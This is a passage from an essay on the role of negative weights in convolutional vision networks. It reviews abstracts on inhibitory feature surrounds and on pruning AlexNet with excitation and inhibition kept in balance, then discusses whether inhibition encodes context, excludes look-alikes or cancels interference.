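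Two other conference abstracts treat excitation and inhibition separately. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, argue that a feature's parts aren't enough to explain it, such as the ears, eyes and legs that excite a rabbit detector. On their account, every feature also has an "inhibitory surround", the set of things that suppress it through negative weights, and this lets a network build many selective features from the same excitatory parts. An ear detector could excite both a rabbit detector and a donkey detector if features of the other animal inhibit each one.

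They tested the account with "virtual lesions" of inhibitory connections and report that the results support it. The abstract gives no figures for these lesions, so it doesn't show how much selectivity depends on inhibition. The theory predicts that a lesion should make a unit less selective, and that the new responses should come from images that contain the parts that excite it. Finding that a lesioned unit fires more often wouldn't be enough to support the theory, since removing any negative input can only raise or preserve the output of the neuron it feeds.

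Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, asked which connections in AlexNet each ImageNet category depends on. They pruned the network by removing the connections with the lowest importance scores, which they computed from activations and gradients. They pruned positive and negative connections separately to keep excitation and inhibition in balance, whereas earlier work had ranked all the connections together.

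Ranking excitatory and inhibitory links together could remove all of a unit's inhibition. Suppose the excitatory links into a unit have scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the inhibitory links have scores of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Keeping the top half of a joint ranking retains all the excitatory links and none of the inhibitory ones. Keeping the top half of each group retains the links with scores of 5, 4, 1.5 and 1, so the ratio of total excitatory to total inhibitory score only falls from 4 to 3.6. Inhibitory links are especially likely to score low if the scores come from images of the unit's own category, because many of these links act on images of other categories.

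Andrade and colleagues extracted 1,000 circuits, one per category. The circuits required 6 per cent of the original network and were 2 per cent more accurate than the unpruned network. They kept about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 per cent in the sixth, where the median link appeared in three of the 1,000 circuits. An earlier abstract on the same network, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, reports that a median of 5.0 per cent of connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score on the abstract's own measure of accuracy.

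The improvement may not come only from the balance between signs, because the method also introduced a new way of dividing the pruning among layers, and the abstract reports the benefit of both changes together. The comparison with the unpruned network is also slightly uneven, because selecting separate links for each category specializes the 1,000 circuits in a way that the single network isn't specialized. The missing control would keep the new division among layers but rank links of both signs together. Even if pruning the signs separately did better than this control, that would show only that the negative links are useful, not what they do, because a circuit would need them both to exclude similar objects and to cancel interference.

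### Context, look-alikes and interference

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce conclude that positive weights emphasize objects and negative weights encode context. At first this seems to conflict with the account in which negative weights exclude look-alikes. A lawn, for example, may be the context for a banana, but it doesn't look like one, so a banana unit shouldn't need negative weights to exclude it.

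In a classifier, however, a background can count against a class without resembling it. Suppose grass appears in 20 per cent of photographs of bananas and 60 per cent of photographs of ducks. Seeing grass divides the odds of a banana against a duck by three. For the scores to give the right probabilities, grass has to lower the banana score by ln 3, or about 1.1, relative to the duck score. A negative weight from a grass feature does this. The same weight also helps to exclude a duck whose bill has excited the banana unit. So in the last layers, inhibition can arise from context and still serve to exclude similar objects, which makes the two accounts compatible there.

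They agree less in the early layers. The opposing curves that inhibit a curve detector are neither dispersed nor part of the background. Inhibition from low frequencies seems to limit the response of neuron 3b:9, whereas low-frequency structure in Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce's output units depends mainly on positive weights. "Negative weights encode context" is therefore best read as describing output units and an average over many channels, not a particular negative weight in mixed3b.

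It is harder to judge whether the negative weights cancel interference. Combined inhibition from many polysemantic neurons might well look like a dispersed texture in a generated image, because no single object would dominate. The division between positive and negative weights disappears without rectification, but this doesn't help to decide. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* notes that superposition is also usually thought to rely on a nonlinearity such as the ReLU to filter out interference. But cancellation alone doesn't obviously explain why positive and negative weights divide so consistently into objects and backgrounds in networks trained in different ways. Context better explains the overall pattern, though some of the weights that contribute to it could still be cancelling interference.

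Removing all the negative weights can't distinguish these possibilities, because it removes every kind together. One could instead remove only the negative weights from channels that respond to grass, then list the photographs that the network newly classifies as bananas. If those weights use context to exclude look-alikes, the photographs should show yellow or curved things on lawns. Photographs of lawns with nothing banana-like on them would suggest interference, provided that the grass channels' activations on those photographs overlap with those of some feature that excites the banana unit.
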